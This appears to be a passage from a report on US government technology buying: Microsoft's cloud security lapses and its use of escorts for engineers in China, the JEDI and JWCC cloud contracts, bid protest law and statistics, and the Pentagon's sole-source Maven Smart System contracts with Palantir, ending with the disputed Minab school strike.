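Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible, and never received the reviewers' negative conclusion. It also says FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. The outside firms that assess a product's security gave little protection, since the vendor chooses and pays them. According to a former reviewer, two such firms told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully check. FedRAMP, which also vets the cloud services through which agencies use AI, has since lost much of its staff.

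### Engineers in China

The Defense Department allows only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft maintained the department's cloud with engineers around the world, including in China. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft dealt with this restriction by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer in China wrote the commands, and an escort pasted them into the government's system.

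The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as a bonus. One escort said their team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. Microsoft replied that its foreign workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it reviewed requests internally. No public evidence shows that any of these engineers did damage, though an escort might not have noticed if one had.

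Microsoft set up the system while it was trying to win federal cloud business. The manager who negotiated with defense officials said they had suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens, but he thought the labor costs would make the cloud too expensive for the government. A former Microsoft vice president said that escorts let the company get to market faster. Microsoft's choice resembles the cost cutting that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described.

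ProPublica found that a Microsoft engineer had warned for years about the flaw that Russian hackers exploited in 2020, but that product leaders dismissed him because they feared that admitting the flaw would hurt the company's chances of winning a huge federal cloud contract. Microsoft says its decision went through several reviews. If ProPublica is right, competition for that contract gave Microsoft a reason to stay quiet about a defect.

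Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts. But the security plan it gave the Defense Department in 2025 didn't mention China or foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. The company stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems in July 2025, days after the story appeared. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern", an outside audit and an investigation. ProPublica noted that a letter of concern is weaker than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract.

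In September the department banned all its cloud vendors from using staff in China, and in December Congress put into law a similar ban that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon didn't answer when ProPublica asked that month how its audit and investigation were going.

No public report describes an agency canceling a Microsoft contract over the email intrusion, GCC High or the escorts. Microsoft did have to make repairs, and it faced congressional hearings and bad publicity. It also changed its behavior each time, usually soon after outsiders exposed the problem.

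### One winner, then four

During the same years, the Pentagon tried to buy computing power for the whole department through a competition. In 2018 it sought bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud Program*. It wanted a single winner, although a GAO protest decision records that the department's market research had found several capable companies and that most of the industry recommended multiple awards. Officials argued that one cloud would be simpler to run and easier to secure.

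Oracle filed protests before the award. The Pentagon narrowed the field to Amazon and Microsoft in April 2019. That June its chief information officer warned that further delay would harm troops (Eversden, 2019, *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*). Microsoft won in October, and Amazon sued the next month, arguing that the department had scored the offers wrongly and that President Trump's hostility toward Amazon had influenced the choice. A judge stopped work on the contract in February 2020. The Pentagon reviewed the offers and chose Microsoft again that September, according to GovCon Wire (2020), but the lawsuit continued.

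In 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, and about two months later, on July 6, the Pentagon canceled JEDI. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the Pentagon said that its needs and the industry had changed. The lawsuit was probably also a factor, since it could have lasted much longer.

The Pentagon then approached a short list of companies directly instead of opening the work to everyone. It hoped to sign contracts by April 2022, the Air Force Sustainment Center reported. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each got a contract in December 2022 under the replacement program, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), according to *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022). This was more than five years after a 2017 memo called for a department-wide cloud, whereas Microsoft's free upgrades reached every military branch in about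 two years.

Agencies have placed about $1 billion in JWCC orders so far. Amazon has received 55 percent, Microsoft 28 percent, and Oracle and Google the remaining 17 percent (Washington Technology, *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract*, 2026). The Navy gave orders to all four companies in June 2026 (Smith, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*, 2026). These totals can't show whether Microsoft lost work because of its security record, since nobody knows what share it would have won otherwise.

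There is also no published evidence that having four vendors made the Pentagon's systems more secure. Showing that would require data such as incident rates for comparable systems before and after 2022, or for different vendors. The clearest security change of the period was the ban on staff in China, a rule that applied to every vendor and followed a news story.

JWCC was also unlikely to affect these problems, because it mainly covers computing infrastructure and the platforms that programmers build on, while the email intrusion and the G5 upgrades concerned office software. The military branches were starting to pay for G5 at about the time JWCC began. In May 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt criticized the department for deepening its dependence on Microsoft when it could have used several security vendors.

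Even with four vendors on the contract, a military program can be as locked in to one of them as before. If it has built its software around Amazon's databases, it may have to rewrite much of that software to move to Google. The Pentagon seems aware of this. In 2026 it sought bids for a successor contract, worth up to $21.6 billion, that requires vendors to support moving data and applications out in standard formats (Edwards 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). The contract also requires logging and monitoring, though one vendor's logs can be much more useful than another's. Only US companies with large enough clouds can bid, which leaves few bidders.

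### The case for one large supplier

Microsoft argues that agencies are safer buying one bundle than combining tools from different companies, because gaps open up between the products. Size also helps, because a company with a billion customers can afford security engineers that no single agency could hire, and may be able to warn other customers when it sees an attack on one. Even while FedRAMP was objecting to GCC High, the Justice Department considered it an improvement on the government's old data centers.

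The Board's findings partly support this. Google and Amazon are also very large, and they had the controls that Microsoft lacked. Large companies can afford good security, but they don't always invest in it. The Board found that Microsoft had given security too low a priority.

Whether several clouds are safer than one depends on how an agency uses them. Suppose each cloud has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and breaches happen independently. An agency with all its data in one cloud has a 5 percent chance of having all of it exposed. If it splits the data equally among four clouds, the chance of at least one breach rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent, but each breach exposes only a quarter of the data. On average the same amount of data is exposed, but exposing all of it at once becomes very unlikely.

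That benefit disappears if the clouds are connected so that an intruder in one can reach the others. Copying data into all four makes outages less harmful but theft easier, because a thief needs to break into only one. The agency's staff must also learn four sets of security settings, and a wrong setting can expose data even when the vendor has made no mistake. For an agency that already lacks security experts, the extra work could cancel out much of the gain.

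## Bid protests and what a losing vendor can challenge

The Pentagon spent three years on its JEDI cloud contract and got no cloud services from it, partly because vendors kept challenging it. Vendors file bid protests to win work, but a protest can also expose a mistake that would have left the government with a worse product. Nobody knows how often that happens. *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena, Persons and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study that Congress ordered in 2016, found no data on how protests affect the purchases themselves.

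### What a protest can correct

In any protest, including the one over the tankers, GAO or a judge checks whether the agency obeyed procurement law and followed its own solicitation, not which product is better. Suppose the benefits agency required claims software that does no worse on handwritten files than on typed ones, then chose a vendor whose tests showed a large gap. A losing vendor could protest, and the agency would probably have to score the offers again. If the solicitation never mentioned handwriting, the losing vendor would have no grounds to protest the gap.

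GAO decided a similar case in December 2024, according to Covington, a law firm that represents contractors. An agency had announced a certification requirement and then awarded the contract without applying it. GAO recommended that the agency score the offers again or change the solicitation. The agency refused because work had continued during the protest and it did not want to interrupt it. It agreed only to repay the vendor's protest costs. GAO then asked Congress to compensate the vendor for preparing its offer, but neither payment would have enforced the certification requirement.

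GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies rarely refuse to follow its recommendations. GAO's report on fiscal 2026, published on November 23, 2026, listed no refusals.

Vendors can also protest the terms of a solicitation before the award. A vendor may argue that a requirement is stricter than the agency needs and shuts out competitors, and the agency must then justify it. GAO generally won't hear a complaint that a requirement should be stricter, because its role is to protect competition. A protest can therefore remove a badly justified safety requirement but generally can't add a missing one. GAO gives agencies more latitude when a requirement concerns human safety or national defense, and in those cases lets them ask for the highest possible reliability.

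Protests also do little about problems that arise after the award. GAO treats poor performance as a matter between the agency and its vendor. A losing bidder who learns a year later that the winner's software misreads one file in ten can't protest unless the agency has changed the contract so much that it amounts to a new purchase. No protest could have addressed VA's unknown queue or Microsoft's stolen key, which came to light years after the government had committed itself.

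Agencies' own use of AI has given losing vendors something new to challenge. In *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, Robles (August 2026) reported on a company's lawsuit alleging that the Army improperly used AI in deciding a $450 million award. The Defense Department increasingly uses AI to evaluate bids.

### How often protests succeed

The figures below come from GAO's annual reports, as tabulated in Crowell's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). They cover only protests at GAO.

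| Fiscal year | Filed | Decided | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The sustain rate is the share of decided cases that the protester won. The effectiveness rate is the share of all protests in which the protester got some relief, either because GAO sustained the protest or the agency changed course before GAO ruled. In 2025 GAO sustained 53 protests, about 3 percent of those filed, so agencies provided nearly all the relief voluntarily.

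The 52 percent rate overstates how many awards were wrong. Lawyers who represent contractors take it as proof that most protests have merit, as three from Covington do in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows*. But most agencies couldn't or wouldn't tell Arena and colleagues why they had taken corrective action. Some were surely fixing real errors, while others may have found it quicker to redo a sound decision than to defend it. An agency that scores the offers again may choose the same winner, and Arena and colleagues could not find out how often protesters end up with the contract. The rate may also leave out errors that no vendor noticed or thought worth the legal fees.

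The table counts cases, and one purchase can produce many of them. The jump in 2023 came largely from protests over a single umbrella contract for IT services, CIO-SP4.

In 2025 GAO sustained protests most often for faulty technical evaluations and unreasonable cost or price evaluations, followed by unreasonable rejection of an offer, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025). The rulings on technical evaluations are encouraging for quality because they mean GAO sometimes catches agencies misjudging how well a product meets the requirements.

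Protests at GAO roughly doubled between 2008 and 2016, then fell by about 40 percent from 2016 to 2025. GAO's suggested reasons for the fall include a filing fee, better explanations to losing bidders and a higher minimum value for protesting some orders. Covington adds that agencies awarded fewer contracts in 2025. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* shows a rise in protests at the Court of Federal Claims, so some vendors may have gone there instead.

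Vendors protest few government purchases. Arena and colleagues found that vendors protested fewer than 3 in every 1,000 defense contracts between 2008 and 2016. GAO's more recent figure is higher, at 1.5 percent of defense procurements, presumably because it leaves out many small transactions. But larger contracts attract more protesters, so a big AI purchase is more likely to face a challenge than these averages suggest.

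### Palantir and the Army's intelligence system

Palantir's suit against the Army is a rare case in which a challenge changed what the buyer received. The Army's intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System, combines reports, maps and sensor data for analysts and commanders. In December 2015 the Army invited offers to develop the next version, including a new data platform, at the government's expense. Palantir, a data analysis company, already sold software that it said could do the job, but it could not simply offer that product because the Army had asked for development work.

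Palantir protested before the award. GAO denied the protest in May 2016, and Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims. It relied on the same 1994 law that requires agencies to give vendors a fair opportunity to compete for orders. The law also requires agencies to buy commercial products where practicable and, before writing a solicitation, to research whether such products would meet their needs, as sold or with some changes.

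In October 2016 the judge found that the Army had known about commercial products but had not properly determined whether they could meet its needs. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it made that determination. The Federal Circuit upheld her decision in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

By then the Army had changed its approach. In March 2018 it gave Palantir and Raytheon places on a contract worth up to $876 million over ten years. Soldiers tried both companies' software, and in 2019 the Army chose Palantir's. The Army had originally compared written promises to build something. Comparing working products gave it a chance to observe quality it could not have seen in a written offer.

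The lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason the Army changed its mind. Congress was also pressing it to use commercial software, and it might have done so without the lawsuit. The courts found only that the Army hadn't looked hard enough at commercial products, not that Palantir's was better than what the Army had planned. A trial with soldiers shows how useful software is in the field but reveals less about security flaws or errors that appear only after years of use.

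GAO and the court rarely disagree, as they did here. Arena and colleagues cite earlier research in which the vast majority of protests taken to both had the same outcome. A smaller company might have given up after GAO's decision.

### Percipient.ai and the would-be subcontractor

Palantir could sue because it wanted the Army's main contract. Many AI companies instead supply one component to a prime contractor, as Google did in its early work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video.

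Percipient.ai sells Mirage, a computer vision product that picks out objects in images. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite pictures for the military and the intelligence services, wanted one contractor to build both a system for storing images and a computer vision system. Percipient couldn't supply the storage system, so it didn't bid. CACI, a large government contractor, won the work in January 2021.

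Percipient then tried to persuade the agency and CACI to use Mirage for the computer vision half of the project. When that failed, it sued in 2023, arguing that the agency was letting CACI develop software it could have bought, contrary to the 1994 law, which extends the preference for commercial products to what prime contractors buy. Percipient asked the court only to make the agency follow the law in carrying out CACI's contract, not to cancel it.

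The Court of Federal Claims dismissed Percipient's case because Congress has barred most court challenges connected with orders under umbrella contracts. Vendors can generally take those disputes only to GAO, and only for orders above $10 million, or $35 million at the Pentagon. A Federal Circuit panel voted two to one in June 2024 to revive the case. The full court then took it over and ruled against Percipient on a different ground in August 2025.

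In *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025), the full Federal Circuit held that only an actual or prospective bidder for the government's contract may sue. A company that hopes to become a subcontractor doesn't qualify, even if it claims the agency is breaking the law. CliniComp had failed the same test when it challenged VA's purchase of a health records system, and GAO already had a similar rule.

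The ruling may spare large software projects repeated interruptions by the courts, since a prime contractor chooses dozens of suppliers and each rejected one could otherwise sue. But the rejected supplier may also be the only outsider who knows that a better product exists and has a reason to say so. After the ruling, an agency whose prime contractor prefers its own software has to find out for itself whether a rival product is better, for example by testing both on the same images.

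No court decided whether Mirage was better than CACI's software. Percipient had an interest in claiming it was, and the agency may have had good reasons for its choice.

### Other transaction agreements

A vendor can challenge even less when the government uses an other transaction agreement, as the Pentagon did with four AI companies in 2025. GAO doesn't regard these agreements as procurement contracts, so it won't review how an agency chose among the companies. It will consider only whether the agency had the legal power to use such an agreement.

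In 2018 the Defense Department gave REAN Cloud a production agreement worth up to $950 million without holding another competition. REAN, a small company, had moved some military software to the cloud under a prototype agreement. The department soon cut the ceiling to $65 million. Oracle protested, and the Government Accountability Office sustained the protest in *Oracle America, Inc.* (2018) because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and REAN had not finished the prototype.

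An agency can avoid the first of those mistakes by mentioning production in the prototype agreement, so GAO's decision stopped one badly documented purchase without requiring a second competition in later ones. GAO also had no reason to consider whether the prototype was secure or reliable, except where that affected whether the company had completed it.

Judges on the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about whether a losing vendor can challenge a development or prototype agreement. In *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. v. United States* (2019), the court refused to hear SpaceX's challenge to agreements for developing rockets because it considered them separate from the later purchase of launches. In *Hydraulics International, Inc. v. United States* (2022), another judge accepted a case about Army prototypes because they could lead to a production contract. Under the second approach,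 a rejected AI company could challenge a prototype agreement that is clearly a step toward a larger purchase. It would still have to show that the agency broke a law or its own announced rules, and far fewer rules apply to these agreements than to ordinary contracts.

### Delay and defensive buying

The main complaint about protests is that they take time. GAO has 100 days to decide a protest, and a timely one normally stops the new contract until it does, although the agency can override the stop for urgent reasons. In Arena and colleagues' data, defense protests took 41 days on average at GAO and 133 at the Court of Federal Claims, where the stop isn't automatic. GAO reported in 2025 and again in 2026 that it had met the 100-day limit in every case. But the government shutdown in late 2025 froze 249 open cases and extended deadlines by as much as 43 days, so some vendors and agencies may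 have waited nearly five months.

Delaying a new system costs money, and it can also reduce safety if that system would fix a dangerous fault in the old one, as with the F100 upgrade kits. If the new system isn't ready, keeping the old one for a few more months may be safer.

The second complaint is that officials change how they buy to avoid protests. Arena and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Timothy Hawkins, Cory Yoder and Michael Gravier, who combined surveys with a statistical model. The study linked fear of protests to compromised technical evaluations, longer preparation, higher costs and unsuitable ways of choosing a vendor. The evidence comes partly from officials' own accounts, and those who dislike protests may blame them for other problems. But the effect is plausible, because a pass-or-fail requirement and a price are much easier to defend than a judgment that one vendor's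 engineers seem more careful. The Air Force moved toward pass-or-fail requirements and price after losing the first tanker protest.

Defensive buying is a particular risk for AI because much of a system's quality is hidden. An official who suspects that a vendor has tuned its model to pass the test may be right but lack the evidence to defend a lower score. If the official then relies on the test alone, the agency ends up choosing on price among vendors that all appear good enough. A solicitation can reduce this problem by stating that officials will run their own unpublished tests and give weight to past failures, which gives them a written basis for a lower score.

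The case for protests is that they make someone check the agency's work. An official who picks the wrong vendor rarely faces consequences, but a losing bidder has a motive to find the error and knows something about the product. A protest also requires the agency to produce its records. GAO often restricts the confidential parts to the companies' lawyers, but it publishes its decisions, so other agencies can learn from the mistakes.

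Daniel Gordon, a procurement lawyer who once ran GAO's bid protest office, concluded in a 2013 article that these benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He argued that critics overstate the drawbacks, since protests affect so few contracts. His argument is a fair reply to complaints about delay but a weaker one to complaints about defensive buying, because an official trying to avoid a protest can write a cautious solicitation that nobody protests.

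Industry representatives told Arena and colleagues that companies would bid less often if the government curtailed protests. Evidence from the Pentagon's small contracts suggests that more bidders would lower prices, but the firms drawn in by advertising those contracts also performed worse on complex work. Where quality is hard to specify, attracting more bids is therefore a weak argument for protests, and catching errors is a better one.

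### Making losers pay

Defense officials have long suspected that incumbents, the companies already doing the work, protest to keep it a little longer. An incumbent that loses the next contract can often stay on under a temporary "bridge" contract while GAO decides. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes this suspicion as a feeling in the market, "whether true or not". Arena and colleagues found the belief common among Pentagon staff, but also found that protesters' success rate stayed steady while the number of protests rose, which suggests that companies weren't filing many weak cases.

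Congress has considered ways to discourage weak protests. According to Venable (2025), the 2025 defense authorization act asked the Defense Department and GAO to propose a trial in which losing protesters would pay. GAO objected that it could already dismiss baseless protests quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop* reports that the Pentagon and the White House budget office kept pressing for losers to pay. The House first proposed making some incumbents hand back their profits.

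Section 875 of the 2026 act contains a milder rule, which the law firm Wiley's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition* describes as scaled back. When a defense incumbent protests at GAO, the contracting officer may withhold up to 5 percent of what the department owes it during the protest. The company loses that money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis. According to JD Supra's *Cracking the Kitchen Sink*, the act gave the department until June 16, 2026 to write the detailed rules and decide whether withholding would be automatic.

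The penalty looks too small to deter a company that protests only for the extra revenue, and it doesn't apply to a weak but arguable case. Suppose an incumbent is paid $3 million a month, 10 percent of it profit, and a baseless protest lets it keep the work for two more months. It makes $600,000 and forfeits at most $300,000. The profit and the forfeit both grow with the length of the delay, so any incumbent with a margin above 5 percent still makes money before legal fees.

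The rule also doesn't cover protests at the Court of Federal Claims, as Pillsbury pointed out when the rule was proposed. An incumbent worried about the penalty could file there instead, but it would have to ask a judge to stop the new contract.

Better explanations to losing bidders may help prevent pointless protests. Industry representatives told Arena and colleagues that the worst debriefings, the sessions or letters in which an agency explains why a bidder lost, were skimpy, adversarial or evasive. Arena and colleagues thought such debriefings may provoke protests. Defense rules now let losing bidders submit follow-up questions and, on larger contracts, give them an edited copy of the decision. Defense contracts' share of protests fell from 50.5 percent in 2018 to 44.2 percent in 2024. Better debriefings may have contributed to the drop, but these figures can't show whether they did.

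## Project Maven and twelve other federal AI purchases

GAO normally decides a bid protest before anyone has used the product for long, so its rulings provide little evidence of how a purchase turns out. GAO went further in its April 2026 review of federal AI buying. It selected 13 AI purchases by four departments and agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials who ran the programs.

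| Buyer | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Maven | Picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess |
| Defense | Cyclops | Improves targeting on the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle |
| Defense | Project Linchpin | Provides shared AI infrastructure and testing for the Army |
| Defense | NIPRGPT | Chatbot for defense staff |
| Homeland Security | Network anomaly alerting | Detects unusual activity on computer networks |
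| Homeland Security | Geospatial damage assessments | Finds damaged buildings in aerial images (retired) |
| Homeland Security | Planning assistance | Helps towns draft disaster plans (retired) |
| Homeland Security | Touchless identity check | Compares faces at airport security |
| Veterans Affairs | Automated Decision Support | Helps assess benefit claims |
| Veterans Affairs | Persyst | Helps detect seizures |
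| Veterans Affairs | SoKat | Looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers (retired) |
| General Services Administration | USAi | Chatbots for federal agencies |
| General Services Administration | Maintenance chatbot | Answers questions about facilities |

The auditors chose these purchases for variety, so the sample isn't representative. They found the civilian cases mostly in public lists of AI projects and in the news, and the military ones in a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They also favored agencies with relatively mature AI programs, and an agency buying its first AI system might do worse.

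GAO says it is too soon to tell which ways of buying work best. It compared contracts under the standard rules with other agreements, and new contracts with orders under existing ones. It did not compare competitive and noncompetitive purchases or measure how often the systems made mistakes. Most of its evidence is what officials said about their own programs. The review is useful mainly for showing where a purchase can go wrong, and Maven is the case with the longest history.

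### Maven's first contracts

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could detect and track objects in the footage.

Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which later took over the image analysis, told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. The vendors worked in short cycles and were supposed to deliver something every week, but the contracts didn't define the requirements clearly, so officials couldn't hold vendors to those deliveries. If a contract requires only an updated model each week, a vendor can send one that misses half the trucks in a video and still meet that requirement.

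An earlier audit, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), was more favorable. It covered four contracts and one research agreement from 2018 to 2020 and found that Maven staff had monitored the vendors' work successfully and followed the rules. Both findings can be true because the inspector general checked whether staff enforced the contracts they had, while GAO's interviewees complained about what the contracts left out. Maven staff had their own measures of the vendors' progress but had not formalized them, so the measures did not bind the vendors.

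Maven officials later wrote more specific requirements into follow-on contracts, including measures of how well the models performed. They also gave relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and tested their products before committing to a larger purchase. These trials are the closest thing to a competition on quality in GAO's review, and they resemble the Army's trial of Palantir's and Raytheon's software with soldiers. GAO gives no error rates from before or after the changes, so it isn't clear how much the models improved.

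It is also unclear how much competition there was in Maven's early years. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* reported that ECS Federal, an IT contractor, had been the main support contractor since September 2017 and had earned more than $364 million from three contracts. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that ECS won an AI research contract worth up to $189.9 million in September 2018 through an Army research solicitation, which may be one of the three.

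Google worked on Maven through ECS until its employees protested and it withdrew in 2018. Microsoft and Amazon then received subcontracts from ECS, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*. Those subcontracts don't mention Maven, so the connection is inferred from other ECS records. Any competition among these companies would have been for subcontracts from ECS, and a company rejected at that level has little power to object, as Percipient.ai found in its own case.

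The Pentagon has also deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS, according to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. The Pentagon confirmed the deletion, citing national security exceptions in the purchasing rules.

### How Palantir became the main supplier

The name Maven now refers to both a government program, which includes the computer vision models that label objects in images, and the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds. The platform combines those labels with many other kinds of data on one map, where a user can choose a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the difference. GAO's account of small trials and performance measures covers the NGA program, so it may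 not describe how the Pentagon buys Palantir's platform.

Palantir joined Project Maven shortly after Google left. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, describes a $91.2 million contract that ran from September 2020 to November 2022. In May 2023 the Pentagon published a redacted notice justifying a further purchase, worth $13 million, without competition. Officials wrote that the competing systems had too few connections to military data and would need "dozens, if not hundreds," more.

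That reason could be given in good faith and still show lock-in. Each connection Palantir built under its earlier contract made it harder for anyone else to compete for the next contract. CSIS cites reporting that the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. If a rival could rebuild each connection for $200,000, an invented figure, all of them would cost about $36 million. That is nearly three times the value of the 2023 purchase, so the rival would lose even if its software were better at everything else.

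The contract grew quickly after that.

| Date | Purchase | Value | How the Pentagon awarded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | ECS Federal's AI research contract | Up to $189.9 million | Army research solicitation |
| May 2023 | Maven Smart System software | $13 million | Sole-source award |
| May 2024 | Maven Smart System for five years | Up to $480 million | Sole-source award after a prototype |
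| May 2025 | The same contract with a higher ceiling | Up to $1.275 billion | Change to the existing contract |
| Summer 2025 | Army agreement for Palantir's products | Up to $10 billion | Merger of 75 existing contracts |

HigherGov lists the 2024 contract as a follow-on to a successful prototype under an other transaction agreement. The Pentagon received one bid. The database's automatic summary labels the award "full & open", but its detailed fields show that the Pentagon did not compete it. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust summary labels in this kind of data. The record doesn't show whether other companies competed for the prototype agreement. If they did, that was the last competition for the product, and it took place before the system had most of its users.

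The 2025 increase modified an existing contract, so it required no new offers. Officials attributed it to growing demand from military commands. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025), an Army official said that having the contract in place early would shorten the wait for licenses and that the Army had not yet decided to buy anything. The contract's ceiling is a limit on orders, and by September 2025 the Pentagon had used only about a quarter of it.

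The Army agreement later that summer covered much more than Maven. According to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025), the Army expected merging its contracts to speed up deliveries and eliminate middlemen's fees. Orders under such an agreement can still be sole-source. HigherGov shows that in March 2026 the Army gave Palantir a $38.7 million order for intelligence software because it believed only one company could supply the software.

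In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A settled budget can make a program easier to manage because staff can plan testing and support years ahead. It also gives the vendor reason to expect that the Pentagon will remain a customer.

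A second Feinberg memo, dated August 4 and titled "Funding Palantir", directed the department to spend up to $243.9 million on the company's services through March 2027. Feinberg praised Palantir's help in finding delays in munitions production, but didn't say which products the money would buy. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026), a Pentagon official said such memos were standard practice and not exclusive to one vendor, but declined to name another company that had received one. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, points out that the memo doesn't mention the written justifications the law requires for sole-source work. Contracting officers could still write them later, but their superiors would already have told them which company to pay.

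Roughly half of the $3.2 billion that federal agencies have committed to Palantir since 2024 came through contracts that no one else bid on, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*.

There is a reasonable case for staying with Palantir. Commanders want one picture of a battlefield, and military data used to sit in separate systems that did not work together. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Palantir's platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the platform needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. A competition that replaced the platform every few years would lose much of this benefit.

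But each system the platform replaces is one fewer to fall back on. VA could stop its health records rollout because most of its hospitals still had the old software.

### Data rights and later competition

A rival's chance of replacing Palantir, or any other AI vendor, depends heavily on what the government owns. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed found data and intellectual property rights difficult. Some officials running established programs said that owning the data should come before owning the algorithm.

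An image model may be out of date within a year or two, but a large collection of correctly labeled images can train the next model, whoever makes it. A new vendor can use the existing labels if the government owns them, but if the first vendor does, the new one has to pay people to label everything again and will include that cost in its bid.

These rights have to be in the original contract, because a vendor has little reason to sell them cheaply once the agency depends on it. Officials in NGA's Maven program told GAO they had trouble deciding, before awarding a contract, which rights they would need to keep later purchases competitive. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out the language, and still wanted more training afterwards. Later Maven contracts had more specific terms on who owned the data.

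One of FEMA's AI systems assessed damage to buildings from aerial photographs after disasters. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it couldn't share the results with other federal agencies or with the states it was working with.

The written terms for the Maven Smart System look better. A Marine Corps message in October 2026 described it as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Owning the interfaces should help with the problem in the 2023 notice, since a new vendor might be able to reuse connections instead of rebuilding them. However, the Pentagon pays for the system through software licenses, and Palantir's documents describe it as running on the Palantir platform. A rival might therefore inherit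 the data and connections but still have to replace the software between them and retrain tens of thousands of users.

The choice of vendor also matters for the components inside the platform. Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced language model in the Maven Smart System, and the Pentagon found it hard to replace quickly when it fell out with Anthropic in 2026.

### The strike on a school in Minab

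The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause is disputed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders can't check either account.

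Palantir has also said more generally that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. That describes how the system is meant to work and fits CSIS's account, in which models mark possible targets in yellow boxes and a person checks them. It doesn't show what happened at Minab. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have displayed it as designed, and a person could have approved the strike because the screen looked convincing.

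A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked at once, and planners may have studied some of the targets for months, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision. The public evidence for the system's success is nearly all about speed. Pentagon officials cite 13,000 targets in 38 days, and the Army exercises measured how few people could do the work. None of these figures measures how often targets were wrongly chosen.

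A contract could require a test of how often a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Testing whether a tired officer will question a target that the system labels with high confidence, or whether a building's use has changed since someone last looked at it, is much harder. These hidden qualities depend on the military's staff and intelligence files as well as the model, and the vendor controls only some of them.

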